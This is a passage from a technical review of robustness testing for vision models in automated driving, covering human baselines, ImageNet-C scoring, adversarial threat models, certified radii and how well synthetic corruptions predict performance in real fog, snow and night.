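This limit was less than a third of the one Sharif and colleagues used for photographs, and it still allowed some changes that fool people.

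A definition that requires a perfect score therefore requires the wrong answer for some images, such as "horse" for a picture that people now see as a bird. Training for a perfect score would encourage the insensitivity that Tramèr and colleagues found in digit classifiers. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their model's score to 79.49%.

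People would score an estimated 90.46% on the full set of altered images. This is an upper estimate because it assumes they would get all 7,371 images right that the model got right. The three people misread more than a tenth of the other 2,629 images before any alteration, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The study is small, and an attack on another model would make different images hard to recognize.

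*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) provides some evidence from larger photographs. People saw pictures of animals for a fifth of a second. The researchers used networks trained to resist attacks to find changes that made people abandon the original category about 90% of the time. Changes designed with ordinary networks had little effect on people.

The right answer for an altered image can depend on how long people look at it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that altered images can bias people who see them only briefly. A system should still report the original object if people recognize it after a longer look, but not if they see a different object however long they look. A test that shows each image for a fifth of a second can't distinguish these cases.

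### How models compare with people

Members of the same group later replaced the single cut-off with a curve. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested 7,718 people and 21 models on 14 kinds of change, with 16 categories to choose from. They plotted accuracy against Δv from 0 to 1 and calculated how much of the human performance each model matched:

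1 − (area by which people lead the model) / (area under the human curve)

If people average 80% over the whole range and lead the model by 20 points on average, the score is 0.75. No model reached 1 for accuracy, and the gap was largest for blur. But the best three models beat people under very heavy Gaussian noise, where Δv was above 0.85.

Those three models also matched or beat people at keeping their answers the same when a photograph was altered, but the comparison favours the models. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, so Shen and colleagues had to compare different people's answers, while they could compare each model's answers with its own.

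Hu and colleagues conceded that their requirements might seem too hard for models, and suggested training on the full range of changes. Shen and colleagues tried this with about 12,000 images. For frost, a standard ResNet-50's score relative to people rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

Models do better in more recent results. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) used six artificial distortions, such as mosaics and pasted-on stickers, that even models trained on images from across the web were unlikely to have seen. It compared 19 people in a laboratory with 58 vision models, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The best model far outperformed the best person on three of the distortions. They were roughly level on the other three, though people were ahead when the vertical-lines distortion was strongest.

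Li and colleagues used different distortions, let people look for 2.5 seconds and picked the best model separately for each condition, so comparing the two studies doesn't show that models overtook people between 2024 and 2025. Neither study tested whether a model can find a small pedestrian in a street scene.

A system can also match people's accuracy but make different mistakes. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found that people's errors on distorted images overlapped more with other people's than with any model's. A detector could therefore match a driver's average accuracy while missing pedestrians whom any driver would see. Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, address this problem by requiring that cases easy for people also be easy for the system. They would check agreement image by image, but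 only where people are right, so that the system doesn't copy human weaknesses.

### Which people, in which conditions?

"A human can see it" could mean that an average person can, that the best person can, or that the majority of a group can. These standards can differ. For example, if five people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Hu and colleagues use average human performance. Salay and Czarnecki refer to a "mature, unimpaired human", whose perception society already accepts as sufficient for driving.

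People also fail in thick fog or darkness, so Salay and Czarnecki end the requirement at the level of fog where human performance becomes inadequate. But people get worse long before they fail completely. Xu and colleagues analysed 65 combinations of distortion and strength. People's accuracy was significantly below normal in all but seven, yet they still did better than guessing in 54 of the 65. Under Hu and colleagues' rule, the requirement would cover only those seven. Much driving in fog probably falls between normal accuracy and guessing, where drivers see less well but carry on. A curve like Shen and colleagues' could set a requirement there by comparing the detector with people at each level of fog.

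Beyond the range, the system has to recognise that it can't see well enough, and people are an uneven guide to this too. *DistortBench* (2026) includes a small test in which three people tried to name the distortion in 256 images. They identified Gaussian blur every time but white noise only 37.5% of the time.

The laboratory task also differs from driving. At 60 km/h, a driver takes about three seconds to cover the last 50 metres to the crossing and can watch the pedestrian move during that time, so the tolerated range could be wider than the experiment suggests. It could also be narrower, because the participants had only one question to answer, while a driver may be tired or looking in the mirror. Hu and colleagues limited the viewing time to make the comparison with machines fair. That is reasonable when comparing abilities, but it is a weak reason to excuse a car from detecting someone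 whom a driver would have had time to see.

A safety case may also require the car to miss fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Salay and Czarnecki call human performance a minimum baseline, so requirements can be stricter, but the experiments can't show how much stricter, because that depends on the risk, as it did for the lane detector. Salay and Czarnecki also want separate measures for different hazardous situations, since mistaking a distant pedestrian for a cyclist may not change what the car does, but the car/not-car experiment gives every mistake the same weight.

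Radiologists would be the natural baseline for chest X-rays, but they are much harder to recruit than 2,000 people online. Lidar and radar have no human baseline, because people don't have those senses. People can look at a plot of lidar points, but their performance will depend on the colours and viewpoint the software uses. VIF wouldn't carry over easily either, since it relies on the statistics of natural scenes. Salay and Czarnecki leave other sensors to future work. Their example is exhaust fumes on a cold day, which can appear as a solid object in lidar data but not in a camera image.

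## Why do research and practice concentrate on image noise and adversarial perturbation?

The experiments that compare models with people use photographs that software has blurred, frosted or covered with noise. Published research on robustness relies heavily on images like these, and on images altered to fool a model. Industry practice is harder to judge. The few available studies suggest that engineers worry about snow, darkness and unusual pedestrians, but have trouble quantifying those concerns.

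### What researchers study

In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) summarised 380 papers published between January 2012 and July 2022, after starting from about 100,000 search results. They found little work on defining natural perturbations, such as the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, and a lot on synthetic attacks and defences against them. Papers on images greatly outnumbered those on text and other data.

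Their search may have biased this result. Their keywords included "adversarial" and "noise" but no word for weather or lighting, and they excluded papers that required specialist knowledge of a field such as healthcare. But Drenkow and colleagues found the same imbalance without any search terms about attacks, so it is probably real.

Noise also dominates research that doesn't involve attackers. This focus is partly reasonable, because among the 31 studies in Drenkow and colleagues' review that compared several kinds of corruption, noise did the most damage in 20 and blur in five. But the damage depends on how much noise the tester adds, so these counts don't show that noise is the biggest problem on the road.

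Hendrycks and Dietterich write that speech recognition researchers concentrate more on street noise, background chatter and wind than on adversarial audio, because these noises are always present and still cause errors. In vision, by contrast, they say "adversarial robustness" became so popular that many papers use it interchangeably with "robustness".

### What engineers ask for

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 19 people at five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. The operational design domain came up in all seven group interviews, and driving scenarios came up in six. One interviewee described collecting more images from parts of the domain where a model does badly, such as night or snow. Another wondered how to tell whether the data cover "enough variety of children". None of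 the paper's five themes is image noise or adversarial perturbation. However, the paper reports only what people said about requirements and leaves their comments on quality for later work.

These engineers found it difficult to set targets. One asked whether finding 99% of objects would be good enough, or whether 100% recall would make up for 50% precision. Another, who works on image quality, could write measurable requirements for sharpness but said that their relation to the model's performance was "not at all linear". This suggests that noise and blur may end up in specifications partly because they are among the few things engineers already know how to measure, even if nobody considers them the main danger.

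For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. Saeeda and Abraham use "requirements debt" to mean requirements that are incomplete, unclear or out of date and cause extra work later. They describe robustness as consistent performance and fault tolerance in unforeseen situations and difficult environments, and they treat cybersecurity separately. One interviewee calculates accuracy for every scenario and takes the worst, which applies a worst-case standard to driving scenarios rather than to patterns of pixels.

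Saeeda and Abraham also conclude that companies put off stress tests as vehicles meet new environments. The passage includes only one quotation, from someone who calls robustness and reliability "super important", so it is weak evidence of how often companies put off these tests or which tests they run. Both interview studies also drew mainly on the Swedish car industry.

Rail provides an example of a broader approach. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) consider it generally impractical to measure a system's overall robustness. For a driverless regional train, they break the concern down into conditions narrow enough to measure, such as fog and heavy rain, and write a pass-or-fail requirement for each. A vehicle used inside a factory would need a different list. They also warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence,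 because its effect on the safety of the whole train may be unclear.

It is well established that research concentrates on image noise and adversarial perturbation, but not that industrial requirements do. Engineers often name the relevant conditions, but the tests with agreed procedures and published scores mostly come from research, and most of those tests measure robustness to noise or adversarial perturbation.

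### How ImageNet-C scores a model

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C in 2019 from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Software applies 15 kinds of corruption to the test photographs, each at five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of the test set. Because the corruptions are fixed, researchers can't pick the ones their own model handles best.

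The score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an older classifier that serves as a reference. For corruption c, the corruption error is:

CE(c) = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five severities)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 results. Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and AlexNet's are 65%, 72%, 80%, 88% and 95%. The sums are 300 and 400, so the model's corruption error for fog is 300/400, or 75%. This means the model makes three quarters as many errors as AlexNet in fog, not that it is wrong 75% of the time.

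A second version of the score first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images. If that rate is 24% for the newer model and 44% for AlexNet, the sums become 300 − 120 = 180 and 400 − 220 = 180, and the relative corruption error is 100%. The newer model makes fewer errors in fog only because it makes fewer errors on clean images.

The table groups the 15 corruptions and shows the average corruption error in each group for ResNet-50, calculated from Hendrycks and Dietterich's results.

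| Group | Corruptions | Average for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | 81.7% |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | 80.5% |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | 69.0% |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | 77.5% |

ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE), an average over 15 kinds of corruption, is 76.7%, and its corruption error for fog is 66%. If it never made a mistake in fog, its mCE would fall by only 66/15, or 4.4 points. Cutting the corruption error by 22 points for each of the three kinds of noise would lower it by the same amount. A developer who wants a better score therefore has no particular reason to start with fog, even if the product will be used in fog every winter.

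Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions in their benchmark, because it should measure how well a model performs on unfamiliar ones. Other research has not always kept training and test corruptions separate. Drenkow and colleagues found 18 studies that trained on corrupted images, and ten of them seemed to test on the same corruptions.

### What an adversarial score or certificate asserts

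An adversarial test needs a threat model, which states what the imagined attacker wants, knows and may do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, list the choices it has to settle:

- whether the attacker needs one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer
- how much the attacker knows about the model, and how often they may query it
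- what they may change, and whether they choose the starting image
- whether the defender can respond after seeing the attack

One review found that more than fifty papers on adversarial perturbation used much the same rules, often without stating them. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random image from the model's usual data, may change its pixel values by up to a set amount, and wins if the model gets the changed image wrong.

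Researchers usually report the model's accuracy on the altered images. A search program looks for damaging changes, but it can miss some, so the published score may be too high. Gilmer and colleagues cite work showing that 18 proposed defences were weaker than first reported. If a model appears to do better against an attacker who knows more, the search was incomplete, because that attacker could always copy the less-informed one.

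A certificate replaces the search with a proof. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe one method, randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and takes the model's most common answer. If the most common class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no change to the image smaller than R can alter that combined answer:

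R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the added noise, and R is measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

This covers every change within the radius, which testing cannot do. But the radius is small for a large image. In a black-and-white picture of 1280 by 960 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.0006 of the full range uses up a distance of 0.64. That brightening is about a seventh of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file with 256 levels.

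The certificate also applies only to the combined answer, not to the original model's answer to a single image. Like local robustness, it guarantees that the answer is stable but not that it is correct. Developers estimate p₁ and p₂ from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

LAION-C, PRBench and Shen and colleagues' continuous scale of visual change have since extended these tests, but all three still start with stored, labelled photographs and require a model to classify the whole image. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 takes more account of context, but it describes how to plan an assessment and supplies no images.

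### Why these tests spread

None of these surveys asked researchers why they chose their tests, so the reasons have to be inferred from what the tests offer.

One reason is that synthetic image changes take far less work to produce than data from real conditions. A program can add fog to an entire photograph collection, and Drenkow and colleagues note that the same programs often transfer easily to new datasets. For real data, one engineer interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues described searching through recordings for the few frames that contain animals, then sending them to people for labelling. Another suspected that labellers are less accurate on images from rainy nights. Some situations are also too dangerous to stage.

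Testers can also reuse the original labels for altered images. If a photograph shows a pedestrian, they assume that the noisy copy does too. Gilmer and colleagues describe the limit on pixel distance as a way of extending labels from known images to nearby ones. The assumption can fail, as the experiments with altered digits showed, but it lets testers use one set of labels for any number of test images.

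Shared rules also make it easy to publish. If a new method lowers the mCE from 76% to 72%, its developers can readily claim an improvement, and other researchers can check it on the same images. It is much harder to compare two detectors that different companies tested on different roads. Gilmer and colleagues see the number of papers on small pixel changes as evidence of how much a measurable goal encourages further work.

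Goodfellow and two co-authors introduced robustness to small pixel changes as a measure for a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped the solutions would carry over to harder problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the most successful methods instead train models directly for this measure, and their benefits don't seem to extend to other kinds of attack.

Limited pixel changes are also easier to use in mathematical proofs. To prove that a model's answer is stable, a program needs an exact description of all the images the proof must cover, and a limit on the largest pixel change provides one. If a pixel has brightness 0.50 and the limit is 0.03, its allowed range is 0.47 to 0.53, and the program can carry such ranges through the network's arithmetic. No comparable formula describes every photograph of a particular crossing in fog. For the same reason, most properties that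 testers try to prove under the formal-methods part of ISO/IEC 24029 concern changes to one known image. Even for simple sets of images, the time an exact calculation takes can grow enormously with the size of the network.

How companies divide the work may also contribute. One interviewee in Habibullah and colleagues' study could estimate how accurate perception must be for a vehicle function, but not how precise the labels must be, because that depends on how the software works. The interviewee said that things easily get lost in so many translations between teams. A noise test needs none of these translations, because the team that owns the model can run it without knowing the car's speed, its brakes or where it will be sold.

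### The case for narrow tests

Some attackers already try to fool image software. Gilmer and colleagues mention people who distort pirated sports broadcasts to get past copyright filters and spammers who hide their text in pictures. Yan and Yin warn that someone could alter a traffic sign to mislead a car's planning software. Average accuracy in ordinary traffic is a poor measure of this risk, because an attacker looks for the model's weakest point and can exploit it repeatedly.

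Artificial tests can also reveal what a model relies on. If a faint pattern of noise turns "pedestrian" into "bush", the model probably wasn't using the person's outline as its developers assumed. Drenkow and colleagues describe research by Geirhos and others, who found that classifiers rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape. Geirhos's team repainted training photographs in varied artistic styles to make texture a less reliable clue. ResNet-50 then used shape more, and its mCE fell from 76.7% to 69.3%. The repainted images contained none of the benchmark's corruptions, so this narrow test had detected an improvement that wasn't specific to it.

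Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar benefit from a defence called adversarial logit pairing. Other researchers had already defeated it, but it still made models noticeably steadier under ordinary small changes such as slight tilts and shifts in brightness. This suggests that such methods can help with problems other than the one they were designed for, although the result covers only small changes, not large ones such as heavy fog.

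The most practical argument for a narrow property is that people can check it. A limit on the loss of recall at a stated level of sensor noise covers little, but it avoids the conflicting verdicts that "the detector shall be robust" allows. The interviewed engineers had a lot of trouble with numbers, so a requirement that people can test is useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for the whole of robustness.

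### Which attacker needs an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers exist, but ask which ones would need to keep their changes invisible. They sort attackers by what they may submit to the system and look for a realistic example of each type.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody could notice | None found |
| Any change that keeps the content | A pirated boxing match, visibly cropped |
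| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Anything that contains the necessary content | Spam or malicious software |
| Anything at all | A false face shown to a stolen phone |

The stop sign is the most common example in the papers they criticise. An attacker who wants automated cars to miss a sign could make subtle changes to it, but this takes skill and may not work on a particular car. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. The same reply applies to Yan and Yin's warning about altered signs, published seven years later, because an alteration can be dangerous even if people can see it.

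The reply is strong but incomplete. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. Covering a sign with a bag also affects every driver, and someone will probably report it, whereas a subtle change might affect only automated cars. Their search for examples was also informal, and they describe the scenarios as sketches. They show that an attacker may benefit from subtlety but is not limited to it, so a defence against only subtle changes leaves the easier attacks open.

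A test on handwritten digits used the best defence of the time, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. Changing only the background around each digit reduced the model's accuracy to zero, though people could still read the digits.

An attacker can leave the image unchanged and wait for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Many defences make such mistakes more frequent, and Gilmer and colleagues argue that this should normally count as making the system less secure.

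Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this. He argues that the total number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them, so developers should estimate how often an attacker will be present and choose the model that does best overall. If a defence lowers accuracy by 2 points when nobody attacks and raises it by 26 when somebody does, it improves average accuracy when attackers are present more than 2/(2 + 26), or about 7%, of the time.

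Goodfellow's real example has nearly the same break-even rate as the invented one. Adversarial logit pairing was worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, while a rival defence was not the best choice at any attack rate. But the 7.1% figure was calculated for one particular attack, and other researchers later got around adversarial logit pairing. If a better attack reduced the gain in the invented example from 26 points to 8, the break-even rate would rise to 20%.

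Gilmer and colleagues direct their objection at papers that promise security, and exempt research that uses small changes to understand how models work. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that such basic research may eventually help security too. A carmaker deciding what to require needs to know how often anyone will attack its cars' cameras before it can use Goodfellow's calculation. To compare the value of defending against such attacks with that of better performance in fog, it also needs to know how often the cars will drive in fog.

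## Do tests on altered images predict performance in real conditions?

Adding fog to stored photographs is easy, but the results help a carmaker only if detectors that do well on those photographs also do well on foggy roads. Researchers have looked for this kind of link in two large comparisons, and found almost none in the 2020 comparison but a strong one in the 2025 comparison. The two comparisons covered different tasks and measured success differently, so both results can be right.

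### Image classifiers up to 2020

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. They call a shift synthetic if someone altered existing images to create it. Their synthetic tests included 38 image corruptions, pictures repainted in artistic styles, and adversarial perturbations. They call a shift natural if the images are unmodified, and they used seven such tests:

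- ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating the procedure behind the original test set
- ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and places
- two collections of video frames, each scored once on a chosen frame and once on the worst of the frames around it
- ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them

Classifiers that were more accurate on the original test images were usually more accurate on the new ones too. For ImageNetV2 the relationship was almost perfect, so a better score there may only mean that a model is better in general. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness, the measure that Ben Braiek and Khomh list:

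ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the original test images, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted ones. The function β, estimated from 78 models trained without special robustness techniques, gives the typical acc₂ for a given acc₁.

They then checked whether models with high effective robustness on altered images also had it on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions, so the corruption results account for only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness between models on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, it was −0.05, which indicates almost no linear relationship.

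Training against adversarial perturbations did help with small changes between video frames, giving models an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of the video collections. But this training also lowers ordinary accuracy, and ResNet-50 models trained this way were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than a ResNet-50 without it.

Averaging results across many corruptions may hide the ones that are useful for prediction. For example, robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur tracked robustness to some natural shifts better than the average did. But no single corruption predicted robustness consistently, and training models on brightness or blur did not make them much more robust to new datasets.

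None of the seven natural tests isolates weather, so the study does not show whether performance in simulated fog predicts performance in real fog. There was also little reason to expect a noise test to predict performance on ImageNetV2, which differs from the original test set in ways that are hard to describe. The study is still good evidence against treating an average over corruptions as a measure of general robustness.

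### What web-scale training changed

In 2020, the only remedy that helped with several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied data, and the gains were small. The best such model lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where 8.6 would have been typical.

A year later, OpenAI trained a model called CLIP to match pictures with captions from the web. It could then classify ImageNet photographs without being trained on ImageNet. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), such models reduced the gap between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones by up to 75%. Taori and colleagues' pessimism about remedies is therefore mostly outdated, but their correlations are still a reason not to use average corruption scores as a general measure of robustness.

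The kind of training data seems to matter more than the amount. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that adding more training data of the same kind does not raise effective robustness. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a CLIP model trained only on natural photographs lost much of its advantage on sketches and other artistic renditions, but its effective robustness on new photographs barely changed. At least some of CLIP's apparent robustness therefore came from similar pictures in its training data.

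The same problem affects ImageNet-C, the benchmark of images corrupted by software. Li and colleagues point out that the web is full of noisy, blurred and foggy pictures, so these corruptions are no longer new to a model trained on it. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) provides some support. CLIP kept 65% of its accuracy on images with added shot noise, a kind of grain. A version trained on computer-generated pictures, which lack such flaws, kept only 36%.

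This is why LAION-C uses strange distortions, such as mosaics and stickers. On a common measure of how much image collections differ, LAION-C is about 70 units from a large set of web images, and ImageNet-C is about 40. LAION-C also separates models better, since many of them now get similar scores on ImageNet-C. But training on the test distortions can undo this advantage. One model's accuracy on mosaics rose from 45% to 81% after such training, though Li and colleagues trained it this way only to show that the task was solvable.

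A pedestrian detector that does well in fog because it saw plenty of fog in training is still a good detector in fog. But its fog score doesn't show that it will cope with conditions it has never seen. LAION-C tests models on unfamiliar alterations, such as mosaics, but drivers don't encounter these on the road, and Li and colleagues did not check whether a good score predicts good performance there. As training sets come to include most realistic conditions, it gets harder to build a test that is both realistic and new.

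### Street scenes in real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made a comparison much closer to driving. They studied semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel as road, person, car and so on. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in typical weather in and around Germany. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes test images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at medium severity, and then on ACDC, a set of real photographs from similar places in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

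Each score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the labelled ones. The table shows how closely models' scores on the altered images matched their scores on the real ones.

| Added by software | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

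Tests on simulated snow predicted performance in real snow well, although the two look quite different to a person. Tests on simulated fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, and less well than tests on simulated frost did. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, so, as expected, it predicts little about performance at night.

The study lists 26 model designs trained on Cityscapes. If they are independent, the measured correlation of 0.35 for fog would be compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.65, while the range for snow would be roughly 0.72 to 0.94. The difference between snow and fog is therefore probably real, but the estimate for fog is imprecise.

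Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers no longer need to photograph bad weather, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the claim. The average supports this only for a rough ranking of models. For a carmaker worried about fog or night, the figures suggest that researchers still need to photograph those conditions.

The average itself is also flawed because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the raw scores without subtracting what a model's score on unaltered images would predict. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on clear images, 40, 50 and 60 with software fog, and 50, 60 and 70 in real fog. The two sets of fog scores correlate perfectly, but the scores on clear images already ranked the models the same way, and software fog lowered each score by twice as much as real fog did. Raw scores can therefore correlate strongly even if the altered images add no information.

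These results conflict with the 2020 study by Taori and colleagues largely because the two studies asked different questions. Agnihotri and colleagues show that a model that scores well on corrupted street images is likely to perform well in real bad weather too. Taori and colleagues asked whether testing on corrupted images provides any information that ordinary accuracy doesn't. The task also matters, because Cityscapes and ACDC show similar streets and differ mainly in weather and light, which the corruptions were meant to imitate.

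### Detectors in real weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a driving dataset, and tested them on unaltered images from ACDC. Their main score, which runs from 0 to 1, averages precision over different levels of recall and gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight. Compared with clear BDD100K images, the score fell by 50 to 63% at night, 19 to 35% in rain, 16 to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog.

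The fog result is less reassuring than it looks because the clear and foggy images come from different collections, with different cameras and streets, so the comparison mixes the effect of fog with the effect of changing datasets. All five detectors did better on buses in fog than in clear weather, but fog is unlikely to make buses easier to see, and the fog set contains only 23 of them. According to *FogDrive* (2026), ACDC includes matched clear photographs of its scenes. Using those as the baseline would have removed most of this problem.

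The night figure has a similar weakness. The night images contain 2,000 labelled cars and only 22 trucks, but trucks make up a quarter of the score. For people, of whom there are 829, the loss at night was smaller but still serious, at 35 to 49%. The best detector, YOLO11m, found 55% of people in clear weather and 36% at night.

Mahin and colleagues also rank the detectors by a "weather robustness index", the average score in bad weather divided by the score in clear weather. Faster R-CNN comes first.

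| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

YOLO11m has the better score in every column except the last. These real detectors, tested in real weather, show the same pattern as the invented detectors A and B. A similar split appears among classifiers. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that conventionally trained models were more accurate than CLIP on most robustness tests, while *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that most CLIP models had higher effective robustness.

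Across the five detectors, the clear-weather score has a correlation of 0.99 with the average score in bad weather, or 0.90 without DETR, which scored far below the others. Five detectors are too few for a firm conclusion, but a developer who wants to pick the best detector for bad weather should first check whether tests with software fog are a better guide than clear-weather scores.

Real test sets also have limits. *FogDrive* reports that ACDC has 4,006 images, about 1,000 of them in fog. An older collection, Foggy Driving, has 101 images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that researchers usually report average precision rather than how a detector performs at the confidence threshold a car would use.

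### Bad light, weather and a half-hidden sign

Most of these tests change one thing at a time, but a driver can meet rain, darkness and a badly parked van together. Even the real-weather collection in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) has 25 scenarios that combine four routes with either a weather condition or a lighting condition, not both. Some synthetic benchmarks do test two changes together. *MSC-Bench* (2025), for example, combines a failed camera with a lidar fault.

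Simulators make it practical to test larger combinations of conditions. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the driving simulator CARLA to model a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). They varied cloud, rain, fog, and the height and direction of the sun, with three settings each. Four levels of obstruction, from a clear view to a sign camouflaged by a fire engine behind it, brought the total to 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4). A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more obstacles, including trees, graffiti and signs altered to fool a model.

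Five detectors looked at each image. The researchers took each detector's confidence that it saw a stop sign, counted anything below 0.20 as zero, and calculated the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how much the detectors disagree. To pass, the mean had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then stay there. They calculated that distance in metres as:

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

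Here s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the grip of the road. With a reaction time of one second and a dry road (f = 0.75), the formula gives just under 26 metres. The study used 25.55 metres.

Disagreement between detectors is a useful warning sign, but only when considered together with their mean confidence. If three detectors are 90% confident and two detect nothing, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44, which shows that the image is difficult. If all five detect nothing, the standard deviation is zero, as it would be if all five detected the object with complete confidence. Vassilev and colleagues call a shared miss a systemic failure. This is the worst case, and a car that relied on disagreement alone would get no warning of it.

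Thick fog and a low sun caused the most trouble among the weather settings. For one detector, YOLOv8, the reported spread was highest when the two occurred together. The study describes several individual approaches in detail, including these:

| Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | High confidence from |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance partly hides the sign, clear day | about 0 | under 13.55 m |
| Same ambulance, heavy rain at night | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
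| Same ambulance, heavy rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Same ambulance, cloud, rain and fog at night | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Altered sign, clear day | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, thick fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

All six approaches failed. In the ambulance cases, the ambulance caused most of the delay in detection, although Vassilev and colleagues conclude that combining conditions makes matters worse. The ambulance alone delayed detection until the car was about 12 metres past the point where it should have started to stop, and bad weather added only another metre or two. The weather also made confidence less steady. In rain at night, confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 and then recovered. Fog and low sun eliminated any confidence the detectors had in the altered sign at 25.55 metres, but the detectors became reliably confident slightly earlier than on a clear day. Because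 these cases were selected, they can't show how often the effects of different conditions add up, or whether conditions together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

The rainy cases are probably worse than the table shows, because the study used the dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 metres for all of them. By the study's formula, a car on wet asphalt with f = 0.25 needs 50.7 metres to stop, and some rainy approaches that passed at 25.55 metres might fail at that distance.

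Simulators are synthetic tests too, so their results also need checking against real conditions. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the CARLA simulator simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur. They made two real drives towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 mph, confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign, then recovered. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was too close to stop in time. The drives confirm that, outside a simulator, partly hiding a sign can make confidence drop suddenly and cause several detectors to miss the sign at once. The drives didn't vary the weather or light, so they didn't test the combinations used in the simulator.

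*DispBench* (2025) rules out simulators such as CARLA for real-world applications. It tested models that estimate distance from two camera views and found that corruptions added to computer-generated scenes gave different results from the same corruptions added to real photographs. However, it compared only two models on the real photographs, which is too little evidence to reject simulators altogether but enough to justify checking them against real images for each task.

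### When is a synthetic test worth running?

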